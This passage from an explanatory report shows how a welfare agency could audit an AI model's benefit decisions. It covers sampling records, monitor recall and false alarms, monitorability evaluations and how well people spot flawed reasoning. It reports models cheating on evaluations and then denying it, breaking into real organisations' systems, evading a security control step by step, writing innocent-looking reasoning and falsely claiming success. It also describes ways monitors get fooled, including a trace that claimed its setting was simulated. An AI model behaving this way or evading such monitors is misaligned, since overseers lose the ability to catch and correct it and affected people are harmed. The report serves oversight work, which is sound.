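To find out whether the surname mattered, the agency has to run the model again. Ezell and colleagues write that a reconstruction may require the complete inputs, the same model version and runtime environment, and settings such as the temperature and random seed. The temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely token, and the seed is the number from which its random choices start. A deployer may not be able to control these conditions. The newest Claude models reject any temperature other than the default, so the agency cannot reduce the randomness this way and has to repeat the run many times.

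Suppose it runs a refused claim 50 times with the original surname and 50 times with another. If the model refuses 45 times in the first set and 15 in the second, the surname almost certainly affects its decisions on this claim. If it refuses 30 and 26 times, chance could easily explain the difference. In either case, the result shows how the model tends to treat the claim, but does not prove what caused the original refusal.

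The reruns should use the stored database replies, since the live database may have changed. This approach fails when the model makes a query it did not make the first time, because the record contains no reply to that query.

A useful test would be to keep the model's original reasoning, change only the surname in the application, and see whether the decision still followed. The encrypted copy does not allow this. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's system discards stored reasoning if the text before it has changed, and Anthropic's newest models may reject the whole request. Encrypted blocks from Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent Claude models also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, so an outside auditor could not use them independently.

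Officials can rerun a decision only while the developer still offers the model that made it. After that, they can read the record but can no longer test it. A successor is a poor substitute, because if it grants the claim, nobody can tell whether the original refusal was a fluke or the developer has since fixed a fault. Even investigators working on a developer's premises can run into this problem, as Wijk and colleagues did when they could not query the main model in the July incident. Taylor counts logging and reproducibility among the neglected areas of oversight research. The agency could ask the developer to keep each version available until the deadline for appealing that version's last decision has passed. If the weights are published, the agency could keep its own copy of the model and the software that ran it.

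### Signs that a record is incomplete

The number of reasoning tokens is one of the easiest things to check, and OpenAI and Google report it with each response. If a response used 4,000 reasoning tokens and the archive holds only 150 words, the archived text is a summary. Claude can skip reasoning on a simple request, so an empty trace is not always a fault. But if the response used thousands of reasoning tokens and the trace has no text, the agency has not stored what the model wrote.

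A response can also break off when the model reaches its token limit, which may happen before it has produced any visible answer. OpenAI marks such a response as incomplete. If the agency's software automatically retries and saves only the successful attempt, the record will omit the first attempt, which might have led to a different decision.

Gaps that follow a pattern are more worrying than scattered ones. OpenAI acknowledged in a thread on its developer forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, that its older o3 model sometimes left out summaries, particularly when the request included tools. An archive with that fault would mostly lack traces for claims that involved a database lookup, which is where two people with the same name would get mixed up.

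Other signs come from comparing parts of the record. A tool call may have no result, entry numbers may skip, or the ministry's access log may show a query missing from the agency's record. If the refusal letter mentions a second job that appears nowhere in the application, the database replies or the trace, the model may have made it up or taken it from a memory or message that nobody stored. If the record gives a general product name instead of an exact version number, the agency cannot be sure which model decided the claim.

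The agency can look for these faults before a complaint arrives. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, has observed that medium-sized companies usually have retention policies but often cannot prove that these cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. Once a quarter, the agency could give 20 old records to an official who has never seen them, ask the official to reconstruct each decision, and note wherever the official has to guess.

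## Choosing which records to read, and what selective review misses

Once its records are complete, the welfare agency has to choose which of its million records a month to read. A trace of 5,000 tokens is about 3,750 words, or 16 minutes of reading. Reading every trace would take some 260,000 hours a month, the work of about 1,600 full-time officials, not counting the time needed to check figures against payslips. AI developers face the same problem on a larger scale. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) discusses the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents generated while solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all.

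Most records will therefore go unread, and what the agency learns depends on how it chooses the ones it reads. Suppose that 1 decision in 10,000, or 100 a month, is bad, meaning that a competent official with the same file would have seen that it was wrong.

### Reading at random

If a share *p* of all decisions is bad, the chance that *n* records drawn at random contain no bad decisions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one decision in 10,000 is bad and officials read 300 records, that chance is 1 − 0.9999^300, or about 3 per cent. They would spend 80 hours reading and very likely find no bad decisions.

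| Share of bad decisions | Bad decisions a month | Chance that 300 records include one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 95% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 26% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 3% | 30,000 |

The table also shows that a random sample can contain no bad decisions even when thousands are made every month. If the agency finds none in a sample of 300 records, it can be fairly confident only that fewer than 1 in 100 decisions are bad.

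Serious failures can occur at lower rates than any of these. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which models were supposed to attack simulated computer systems. In six runs, a model had reached the open internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. Someone reading 300 runs chosen at random would have had about a 1 per cent chance of opening one of the six, and would have had to read about 55,000 for a 95 per cent chance.

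Reading records at random is still worth some of the agency's time because it is the only method that does not depend on anyone's idea of what a bad decision looks like. It also gives an unbiased estimate of how common a fault is, which flags and complaints cannot provide.

### Reading what a monitor flags

A monitor can check every record and flag the suspicious ones. Its recall is the share of bad cases that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. With a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, a month's records divide as follows.

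| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 5,000 | 5,080 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 994,900 | 994,920 |

Eight full-time officials could read the flagged records. About one in 64 of these would be bad, compared with one in 10,000 among all records, so the officials would find far more bad records per hour than by reading at random. The other 63 would be false alarms, because nearly all records are harmless and the monitor wrongly flags one in 200 of those.

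The number of available readers therefore limits how sensitive the monitor can be. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) observes that review capacity, rather than an accuracy target, determines the false positive rate an organisation can accept. If the agency's officials could read only 1,000 flagged records a month, the agency would need a false positive rate below 0.1 per cent. It could lower the rate by raising the score at which the monitor flags a record, but it would probably miss some of the 80 bad cases too. Some monitors cannot be adjusted far enough. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 0.3 per cent of harmless records, it will produce about 3,000 false alarms a month even if it flags only the records with that score.

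A false positive rate of 0.5 per cent may also be optimistic. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tested two versions of a monitor. The first examined every action an AI agent took, caught 81.5 per cent of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 11.8 per cent of safe ones. The second examined only the actions that a preliminary filter had picked out. It used 69 per cent fewer tokens, caught 72.8 per cent of unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 5.9 per cent of safe ones. These false positive rates are rough, because the test included only 68 safe runs, of which the two versions wrongly flagged eight and four. But if the agency's monitor had the same false positive rate as the second version, officials would receive about 59,000 false alarms a month. The second version also missed some unsafe runs for reasons other than the filter. In five of the ten that only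 the first version caught, it had examined the relevant actions but rated them too mildly or found too few of them suspicious.

The 20 bad decisions that the agency's monitor misses are now very hard to find. They make up about one in 50,000 of the unflagged records, so by the formula above, officials would need to read about 149,000 unflagged records for a 95 per cent chance of finding even one bad decision. The formula allows for drawing the same record twice. If officials never repeat a record, they need to read about 138,000, which would take 36,000 hours.

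*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends sampling unflagged cases to estimate what a monitor misses. When faults are this rare, a sample of practical size can rule out only an extremely poor monitor. It takes less work to plant 100 claims that contain known errors, as the agency would to test its staff. If the monitor flagged 80 of them, it would probably catch between 71 and 87 per cent of errors of that kind. The agency would learn little about kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

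### When the reviewer is wrong too

An official can read a flagged record and still miss what is wrong with it. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research report that nobody has published a test of the human reviewers who check what AI developers' monitors flag. Any error rate for the agency's staff is therefore an assumption, and the actual rate will depend on the task and the information the reviewer has.

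Suppose that officials recognise 70 per cent of the bad decisions they read and mistake 2 per cent of the harmless ones for bad. They would correct 56 of the 80 bad decisions that the monitor flagged, but would also reopen 100 sound ones. The scheme as a whole would have a recall of 56 per cent, although the monitor's recall, reported alone, would be 80 per cent. With random reading, officials would need to read about 43,000 records instead of 30,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of recognising at least one bad case.

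Officials who see sixty-three false alarms for every real case may also come to expect that the next record is harmless. Airport security has a similar problem. Pistillo and colleagues cite the US Transportation Security Administration's solution, which is to project images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and count how many they spot. They propose planting flaws throughout the work of AI agents and measuring the share that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. They add that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers perform, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

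### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI uses flagged review for its internal coding agents. An AI monitor reviews the full history of a conversation, reportedly within 30 minutes of its end, and escalates worrying cases to people. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from OpenAI's published figures that the monitor escalated only 0.001 to 0.01 per cent of trajectories (the full sequence of an agent's reasoning and actions in one run).

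At those rates, the welfare agency's officials would receive between 10 and 100 records a month. If they received ten, they could correct at most ten of the 100 bad decisions, however well the monitor selected them. OpenAI's agents may misbehave less often than the agency's model makes mistakes, in which case a low rate would be appropriate. But the rate would also be low if the monitor were missing most of the misbehaviour.

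OpenAI offers some evidence against that possibility. It reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that this tells outsiders little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. That objection seems right, because a monitor that caught every blatant case and no subtle ones would pass the same test. OpenAI also says its monitoring covers "most" deployment settings, so an unknown number of runs go unmonitored, and it lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

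Anthropic has published more about what happens after its own monitors flag a transcript. They flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts, or one in 2,000. At the same ratio, the agency's officials would read two or three of their 5,080 flagged records. Anthropic also tests its monitors with synthetic transcripts that contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. It reports how often the monitors flag these transcripts but, as GovAI points out, not how many then pass the filters and reach a person.

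GovAI wants companies to publish the share of outputs they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers, the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate, and how long the process takes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators working within a company could count how many flagged trajectories the filters discard. The agency could ask any firm that sells it a monitor for the same figures.

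### AISI's search for cheating

AISI searched its stored records to find out how often models cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The models had to break into simulated systems within set rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it was a shortcut to the goal and either fell outside the task's scope or broke its rules. An AI monitor read the full record of each run and labelled both the run and its individual actions. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much it missed.

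The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, cheated in some runs, and gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI calls its results lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. If the monitor caught 80 per cent of the cheating and raised no false alarms, a measured rate of 14.1 per cent would mean a true rate of about 17.6 per cent. AISI did not make this correction, and doing so would be risky. The cases that people found by hand were probably easier to spot than average, so testing the monitor on them would likely overstate its recall and make the corrected rate too low. Any remaining false alarms would make it too high.

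CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also treats the results of its log search as lower bounds. It found that models had solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3 per cent of its logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. Unlike AISI's figure, this one excludes failed attempts to cheat.

Cheating was common enough in AISI's tests to find without an elaborate search. It occurred in 14.1 per cent of runs, so a random sample of 20 would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case. The monitor was useful for measuring how the rate and type of cheating varied between models. The agency can likewise expect to find its most common faults, such as misread payslips, by reading a few dozen random records, and can reserve its monitor for rarer ones.

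### People who never complain

The agency might leave the choice of records to applicants. Someone who complains about a refusal identifies a record worth reading, without the agency having to search for it, and often knows which fact is wrong.

An applicant can complain only about an error she can recognise. If the model looked up another person's earnings, the refusal letter may say only that her income is above the limit, and she cannot see the database query. She may assume that the agency counted income she had forgotten, or that the rules have changed. A family that receives 90 euros a month too little has even less reason to suspect an error, since its claim succeeded. Hardly anyone complains about receiving a benefit they were not entitled to until the agency asks for the money back.

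Victims with far more resources than a benefit applicant can also fail to notice harm. Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations, one of which was a security company. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three, and neither had detected the intrusion. If Anthropic had waited for complaints, it might never have read those transcripts.

A deployer can look for weaker signs of dissatisfaction. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI had AI models search ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. Those conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. The models also found some failures that users did not appear to have noticed. But a signal that only doubles the rate would still leave the agency with many records to read. If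 it raised the share of bad decisions from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000, officials would have to read 15,000 records for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A formal complaint is probably a much stronger sign of a bad decision than a change of mood.

Complaints also give a distorted picture of where the errors are. Suppose the model wrongs equal numbers of applicants in two groups, but 30 per cent of those wronged in the first group complain and only 10 per cent in the second, perhaps because fewer people in the second group read the language of the letter well or know someone who can help. The complaints file will contain three times as many errors from the first group. If the agency used the file to decide what to fix, it would neglect the people least able to contest a decision.

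### Faults that no single record shows

Suppose the model refuses 20 per cent of applicants with one kind of surname and 22 per cent of otherwise similar applicants with another, because it is slightly less generous to the second group in borderline cases. Each refusal cites a real ground, and an official who reads the record finds the decision defensible. If officials read 150 records from each group, they can expect about 30 refusals in the first and 33 in the second, a difference nobody would find remarkable. But if the second group has 100,000 applicants a month, the gap means 2,000 extra refusals a month.

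The agency needs about 6,500 decisions from each group to tell a gap of that size from chance with reasonable reliability. It has these in its archive and can count them by surname without reading them. The count does not explain the gap, which could come from real differences in income or rent. The agency could then rerun a sample of claims with the surnames swapped, as it would for a single disputed refusal.

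For faults that are harder to count than refusals, a monitor can summarise the faults in each record, and another program can group similar summaries. Sheahan's team did this with the failures it had detected in conversations, and the groups reproduced known differences between successive OpenAI models without anyone specifying what to look for. In one failure, an assistant ended almost every message with the same offer of further help, which was harmless each time but annoyed the user after eight in a row.

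The problem also arises within one long record. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that got around a security control through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable on its own. A monitor that approved or blocked single actions was poorly suited to catching this. OpenAI paused the model's use and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory and can halt a session. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. An official who reads only the last step of a benefit decision could likewise miss a problem that is visible only across several steps.

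### Grounds the model never wrote down

Officials and monitors cannot find in a trace what the model left out. In AISI's tests, models often cheated without writing any reasoning about it in their traces. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, decides how much reasoning to write for each action, and it rarely wrote anything before the action that AISI classed as cheating. When AISI asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

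AISI could detect the cheating because its monitor checked the model's actions as well as its reasoning. Many of the welfare agency's errors leave similar evidence in the actions, such as a query for the wrong person's earnings. But no single record would show a bias against certain surnames. If the model never writes that the surname mattered, both a monitor that searches traces for mentions of surnames and a careful official will pass every one of these refusals. Reading more records would not help, so the agency would have to compare refusal rates across surnames and rerun cases with the surname changed.

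A trace can also mislead a monitor through what it includes. After its July disclosure, Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read the model's reasoning would have caught the incidents, and found that they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The trace included reasoning that the model's surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place. An official who reads a fluent explanation of a refusal before looking at the payslip could make the same mistake. The agency could run one monitor on the inputs, queries and decision without the trace and another on the full record, and send officials the cases where the two disagree.

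### Harm done before anyone looks

Selective review happens after the decision, so the amount of harm depends on how quickly someone reads the record and acts on it. Pistillo and colleagues describe one fast response, in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face after OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, including an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

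Having too few readers can cause long delays even if nobody overlooks anything. If the welfare agency had four officials to read its 5,080 monthly flags, they could read about 2,500 a month, and the queue would grow by more than 2,500 each month. After half a year, a newly flagged refusal would go unread for about six months if officials took the records in order. They should probably start with applicants who have no other income, because their losses grow fastest.

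Reviewers can also miss harm because their search leaves out the relevant records. Anthropic found its first three incidents in July, the earliest from April. The AI agent it used to choose which transcripts to scan had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed in Anthropic's records for seven months.

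A monitor can also be off without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use stopped the system from blocking dangerous requests and recording flags, so no flagged chat reached a reviewer. Because the raw transcripts still existed, Anthropic later had a model read them, and it flagged 1,197 as high-risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. The agency could guard against this by planting one bad claim a day and checking that a flag arrives.

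### Dividing the reading time

Each way of choosing records finds cases that the others miss, so the agency should combine them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) recommends a mix of random, stratified and risk-based selection for a related task, checking whether researchers understand the work AI systems do for them. With about ten full-time officials, the welfare agency could divide a month's reading as follows.

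| Selection | Records | Hours | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 5,080 | 1,350 | Correcting individual decisions |
| Unflagged but high-risk | 900 | 240 | Finding what the monitor misses |
| Random, from all records | 300 | 80 | Estimating common faults and noticing unexpected ones |

The middle row accounts for a small part of the work but can be productive. Suppose that 10 of the monitor's 20 misses are among 5,000 unflagged records in which the earnings database returned more than one person with the applicant's name. If officials read 900 of these records, they have an 86 per cent chance of opening at least one bad case, compared with about 2 per cent if they read 900 unflagged records chosen at random.

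The gain depends on guessing correctly where the risk is. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* suggests several places to look, including results close to a threshold, runs that hit tool errors or length limits, and successes that took suspiciously few steps. For the agency, these would be incomes within a few euros of the limit, failed database queries, and refusals after almost no reasoning. The guide also notes that reading only the start and end of some transcripts lets a reviewer cover more in the same time. An official who spent four minutes on each record instead of 16 could open four times as many, but would overlook a mix-up in the middle of the trace.

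Because the agency reads a larger share of some kinds of record than others, it has to weight the errors it finds when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose officials are looking for letters that state the wrong income. They read 600 of the month's 200,000 refusals and find six such letters, then read 400 of the 800,000 grants and find one. The error rates are 1 per cent for refusals and 0.25 per cent for grants. Weighted by each group's share of all decisions, these give an overall rate of 0.4 per cent, or about 4,000 faulty letters a month. Dividing the seven errors by the 1,000 records read would give 0.7 per cent, or 7,000 letters, which is too high because refusals make up 60 per cent of the sample but only 20 per cent of all decisions. With so few errors found, even the weighted figure is only a rough estimate.

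The random sample should stay separate from the other records, and officials should take even one bad decision in it seriously. If only 1 decision in 10,000 were bad, a random sample of 300 records a month would include a bad one about once every 33 months. If one turns up in the first month, the true rate is probably much higher than the agency assumed, and it should search the whole archive for the same fault. Anthropic ran a similar search after discovering its fourth incident. It scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

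## Reading a trace: what human and AI readers detect

An official reviewing a refused claim might uphold the refusal even though the model used the earnings of someone else with the same name. The trace may have contained no sign of the mix-up. It may have included an employer the applicant never worked for, which the official overlooked. Or the official may have spotted the mix-up but assumed that the applicant's own income was also too high. Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, recommend testing separately whether useful evidence is available, whether the reader interprets it correctly, and how it affects the reader's decision. The agency would need better records for the first failure, better readers for the second, and a better review procedure for the third.

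### How OpenAI tests an AI reader

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) measures how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model. For example, if a model reasons in French, a monitor that can't read French will learn nothing from the reasoning, however honest it is.

To score a monitor, researchers need to know what the model really did. OpenAI's 13 evaluations establish this in three ways.

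An intervention evaluation changes one thing in the model's input and checks whether its behaviour changes. In one such evaluation, the model gives advice on subjects such as personal finance and parenting, and its stored notes about the user either include or omit a demographic detail such as gender. If the detail changes the advice, the monitor should find evidence of that influence. This is the evaluation closest to the welfare agency's worry about surnames.

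A process evaluation uses problems that can be solved in only a few known ways. One physics question gives the lifetime of a muon, a short-lived particle, and the distance it travels, and asks for its speed. Experts listed three methods, one of which uses the Lorentz factor. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find that method in the trace.

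In an outcome-property evaluation, the result shows what the model did. The researchers set programming tasks that no honest solution can complete, for example because the required running time is unachievable. If the program passes its tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should detect the cheating.

### One score for recall and false alarms

Guan and colleagues score monitors with a metric called g-mean²:

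g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the monitor's recall. The true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it leaves unflagged, or one minus the false positive rate. The welfare agency's monitor has a recall of 80 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, so it scores 0.80 × 0.995 = 0.796. A monitor that flags cases by tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything, or nothing, scores 0. Accuracy would be a poor substitute for this score, because a monitor that never flags anything is 99.99 per cent accurate when 100 decisions in a million are bad.

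The score does not depend on how common bad cases are, which lets researchers compare models that misbehave at different rates. For the same reason, the agency cannot tell from the score how many false alarms to expect. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent would spare its officials 4,000 false alarms a month but raise the score only from 0.796 to 0.799. An agency choosing between monitors should therefore ask for both rates.

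Intervention evaluations need a modified version of recall, because nobody can tell which individual decisions the intervention changed. In the earlier example, the model refuses a claim in 45 of 50 runs with the applicant's surname and in 15 of 50 with another. About 15 of the 45 refusals would probably have happened anyway, so the surname accounts for at least 30 of them. A monitor that reports the surname's influence in 30 or more of the 45 traces scores 1 for recall, and one that reports it in 20 scores 20/30, or 0.67.

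The researchers always tell the monitor that the model received the intervention, even when it did not, so that the monitor cannot work out the answer from its instructions. False alarms in either set of runs lower the score. If the monitor wrongly reports an influence in 2 of the 50 runs with the other surname, and in none of the 5 grants with the original one, its true negative rates are 0.96 and 1. The formula multiplies the modified recall by the square root of the product of these two rates, which gives 0.67 × √(0.96 × 1), or about 0.65.

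The result is unreliable when the intervention has little effect, because chance differences between the two sets can look like influence. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that such noise had produced an apparent drop in monitorability late in one model's training. They now use some of the runs to select cases with a clear effect and the rest to calculate the score.

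### What a monitor gains from the trace

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors could catch models cheating during training by reading their traces. Guan and colleagues later tested a wider range of behaviour, mostly using GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor. They gave it only the trace, only the actions and final answer, or everything. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the trace was substantially more effective than monitoring actions and answers in almost every setting. Monitors that saw everything generally did best, so the agency has good reason to give its monitor the database queries as well as the trace.

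The trace helped much less in some tests. Monitorability was very low in a test where the model judges who is in the wrong in a personal anecdote and the monitor has to detect whether the model is siding with the user to please them. Monitors also missed some false reports of success in a test where the model lacks the tools or information to finish a task. Guan and colleagues suggest that such a simple lie probably requires no written reasoning. The agency's model could similarly claim to have checked an attachment it never opened. If opening an attachment requires a tool call, a reader could detect the lie from the log, whatever the trace contained.

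Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a small model with more room to reason could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and be easier to monitor, though it used more computation. But at the reading speed assumed earlier, an agency official would need more than an hour to read a trace of 20,000 tokens, so a model that is easier for a monitor to check may be impractical for a person to review.

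The agency could also question the model after the decision. OpenAI asked its models, with their original reasoning still available to them, whether they had relied on a hint or done anything improper. Monitors did better with this follow-up, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the new trace the model wrote while considering the question. Its answer alone helped less, so an agency that receives only answers and summaries would probably see a smaller gain.

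All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have made OpenAI's models look easier to read than other companies' models. Other developers can now run many of the same tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used them to compare the Beam model with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with published weights, and found that they matched on the process tasks. The 2025 scores are also no guide to current models, since AISI reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

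### When the reasoning looks innocent

Baker and colleagues also found that a model can write a harmless-looking trace while doing something harmful, as *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) recounts. Guan and colleagues deliberately trained models to obscure their reasoning, to test whether their evaluations would detect this. Scores fell sharply when the reasoning was obscure in general. When the training discouraged only a few specific topics, the score fell slightly on one of the 13 evaluations. A developer that ran only a few tests could easily have missed that drop.

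*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, September 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The agency's monitor would have little evidence besides the reasoning when looking for surname bias in a single record.

AI readers may also be easier to persuade than people. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 ratings from people and 13,600 from AI models of how plausible various answers to common-sense questions were. Arguments written by an AI model, for or against an answer, shifted both sets of ratings, but they shifted the AI models' ratings more. The monitor in the Claude Mythos 5 incident was similarly persuaded when it dismissed the incident because the trace described a simulation. Guan and colleagues, while monitoring their own training runs, also found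 a few cases in which text in the final response had fooled the monitor.

### What people catch

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice flawed reasoning. They showed each of 800 crowd workers a picture, a short scenario, and an AI model's moral judgment with its reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. In some cases, they had removed an important step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or invented a detail. When the reasoning had no error, 15.5 per cent of readers still reported one, giving a true negative rate of 84.5 per cent. OpenAI's formula can then be applied to human readers.

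| Planted error | Readers who reported an error | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 69% | 0.58 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 0.56 |
| Omission | 39% | 0.33 |

The readers did only slightly better on omissions than the coin-tossing monitor's 0.25. Park and colleagues gave AI models the same task, and they too found omissions much harder to detect than the other errors. Omissions were also the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning of the six models they examined. The agency's officials would face a harder task. The crowd workers could compare the reasoning with the picture and scenario, but comparing a trace with the application would not show an official that the surname played a part.

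Confident wording also reduced the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39 per cent compared with neutral wording, although readers did not say they trusted the model more. Their trust closely followed whether they agreed with the verdict. An official who thinks a refusal is probably right may therefore read the reasoning behind it less critically.

People can do much better on short, clear traces. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested 50 people recruited in university classes on traces averaging about four steps, some containing a single planted error. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5 per cent of the errors and wrongly flagged 7.7 per cent of the correct traces. When the model had first written a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1 per cent and wrongly flagged 19.2 per cent.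 Slightly more participants still preferred the planned format overall. The figures are rough, with at most 50 judgments per format, but they are a reason not to choose a display just because officials like it.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated the raw traces of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, as harder to understand and more mentally demanding than summaries or explanations written afterwards.

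### Whether decisions improve

Finding an error in a trace is useful only if it leads to a better decision. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high-school graduates to judge whether an AI model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems were correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 participants saw different material alongside the answers.

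| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures support a narrower conclusion. The trace helped people recognise right answers but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. People did best on wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the difference between 54 and 47 per cent could easily be chance.

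A larger experiment found that full traces could make people less accurate. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people worked on ten logic problems with help from an AI that got five of them right. People who saw only the AI's answers solved 6.18 problems on average, and those who saw full traces solved 5.46, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Both groups believed they had solved about 7.9. The traces may not have been the only cause, because the full-trace group used a different model and had to press a button to see its answer. A group that saw summaries used the same model as the answer-only group, which makes that comparison cleaner. Summaries increased trust in the AI but did not improve scores.

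Traces also lengthened the sessions, from an average of 43 minutes with answers only to 51 with full traces and 59 with summaries. Some of the extra time went on additional questions about the reasoning, so reading alone probably added less.

*LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, and their accuracy was 29 per cent higher when they had an AI model's explanations. The sample is small, and people who follow mostly sound explanations can score higher without getting better at spotting bad ones.

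None of these experiments measured professional reviewers doing their own work. Most participants were students, crowd workers or other volunteers. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) recruited experienced users of reasoning models, but only nine, and its purpose was to learn how they inspect traces in order to design a better tool. A benefits official might catch more errors than a student because the official knows what a payslip should look like, but might catch fewer on the fortieth record of the week. The agency cannot work out from the published figures how well its own staff would do, so it will have to test them.

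### Questions to put to a trace

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that software should prompt people to reason for themselves before it shows them a model's reasoning or answer. The agency could have officials read the application, payslips and database replies first and write down a provisional decision. They would then open the trace with specific questions:

1. Which fact decided the claim, and where in the record does it come from?
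2. Do the names, dates and amounts in the trace match the original documents?
3. What in the application should have mattered but does not appear in the trace?
4. Does any step contradict an earlier step, the decision or the letter?
5. What is the strongest case for the opposite decision?

Officials should spend the most time on the third question, because readers are worst at noticing omissions. To answer it, they need a list of what a sound decision must consider, such as income, rent, household size and any recent change of job. The list should come from the benefit rules, since a list drawn from the trace would omit whatever the trace omits. The fifth question is based on the arguments for and against in Palod's experiment. An official who cannot answer the first question from the record should not rely on the trace to uphold the refusal.

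### Blind second readers

A second official can read the same record without knowing what the first one decided. If each recognises 70 per cent of bad decisions and they miss cases independently, together they catch 91 per cent (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). If each wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless records, together they flag about 4 per cent. The agency's monitor raises 5,000 false alarms a month, so adding the second official would increase the number of sound decisions reopened each month from 100 to about 200.

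Two readers probably do not miss bad decisions independently, since the same omission can escape both. Suppose half the bad decisions are easy, with a 95 per cent chance that an official will recognise them, and half are hard, with a 45 per cent chance. Each official catches 70 per cent on average, but two together catch about 85 per cent, rather than the 91 per cent expected if their misses were independent. Their mistakes might be more independent if one concentrated on the trace and the other on the documents.

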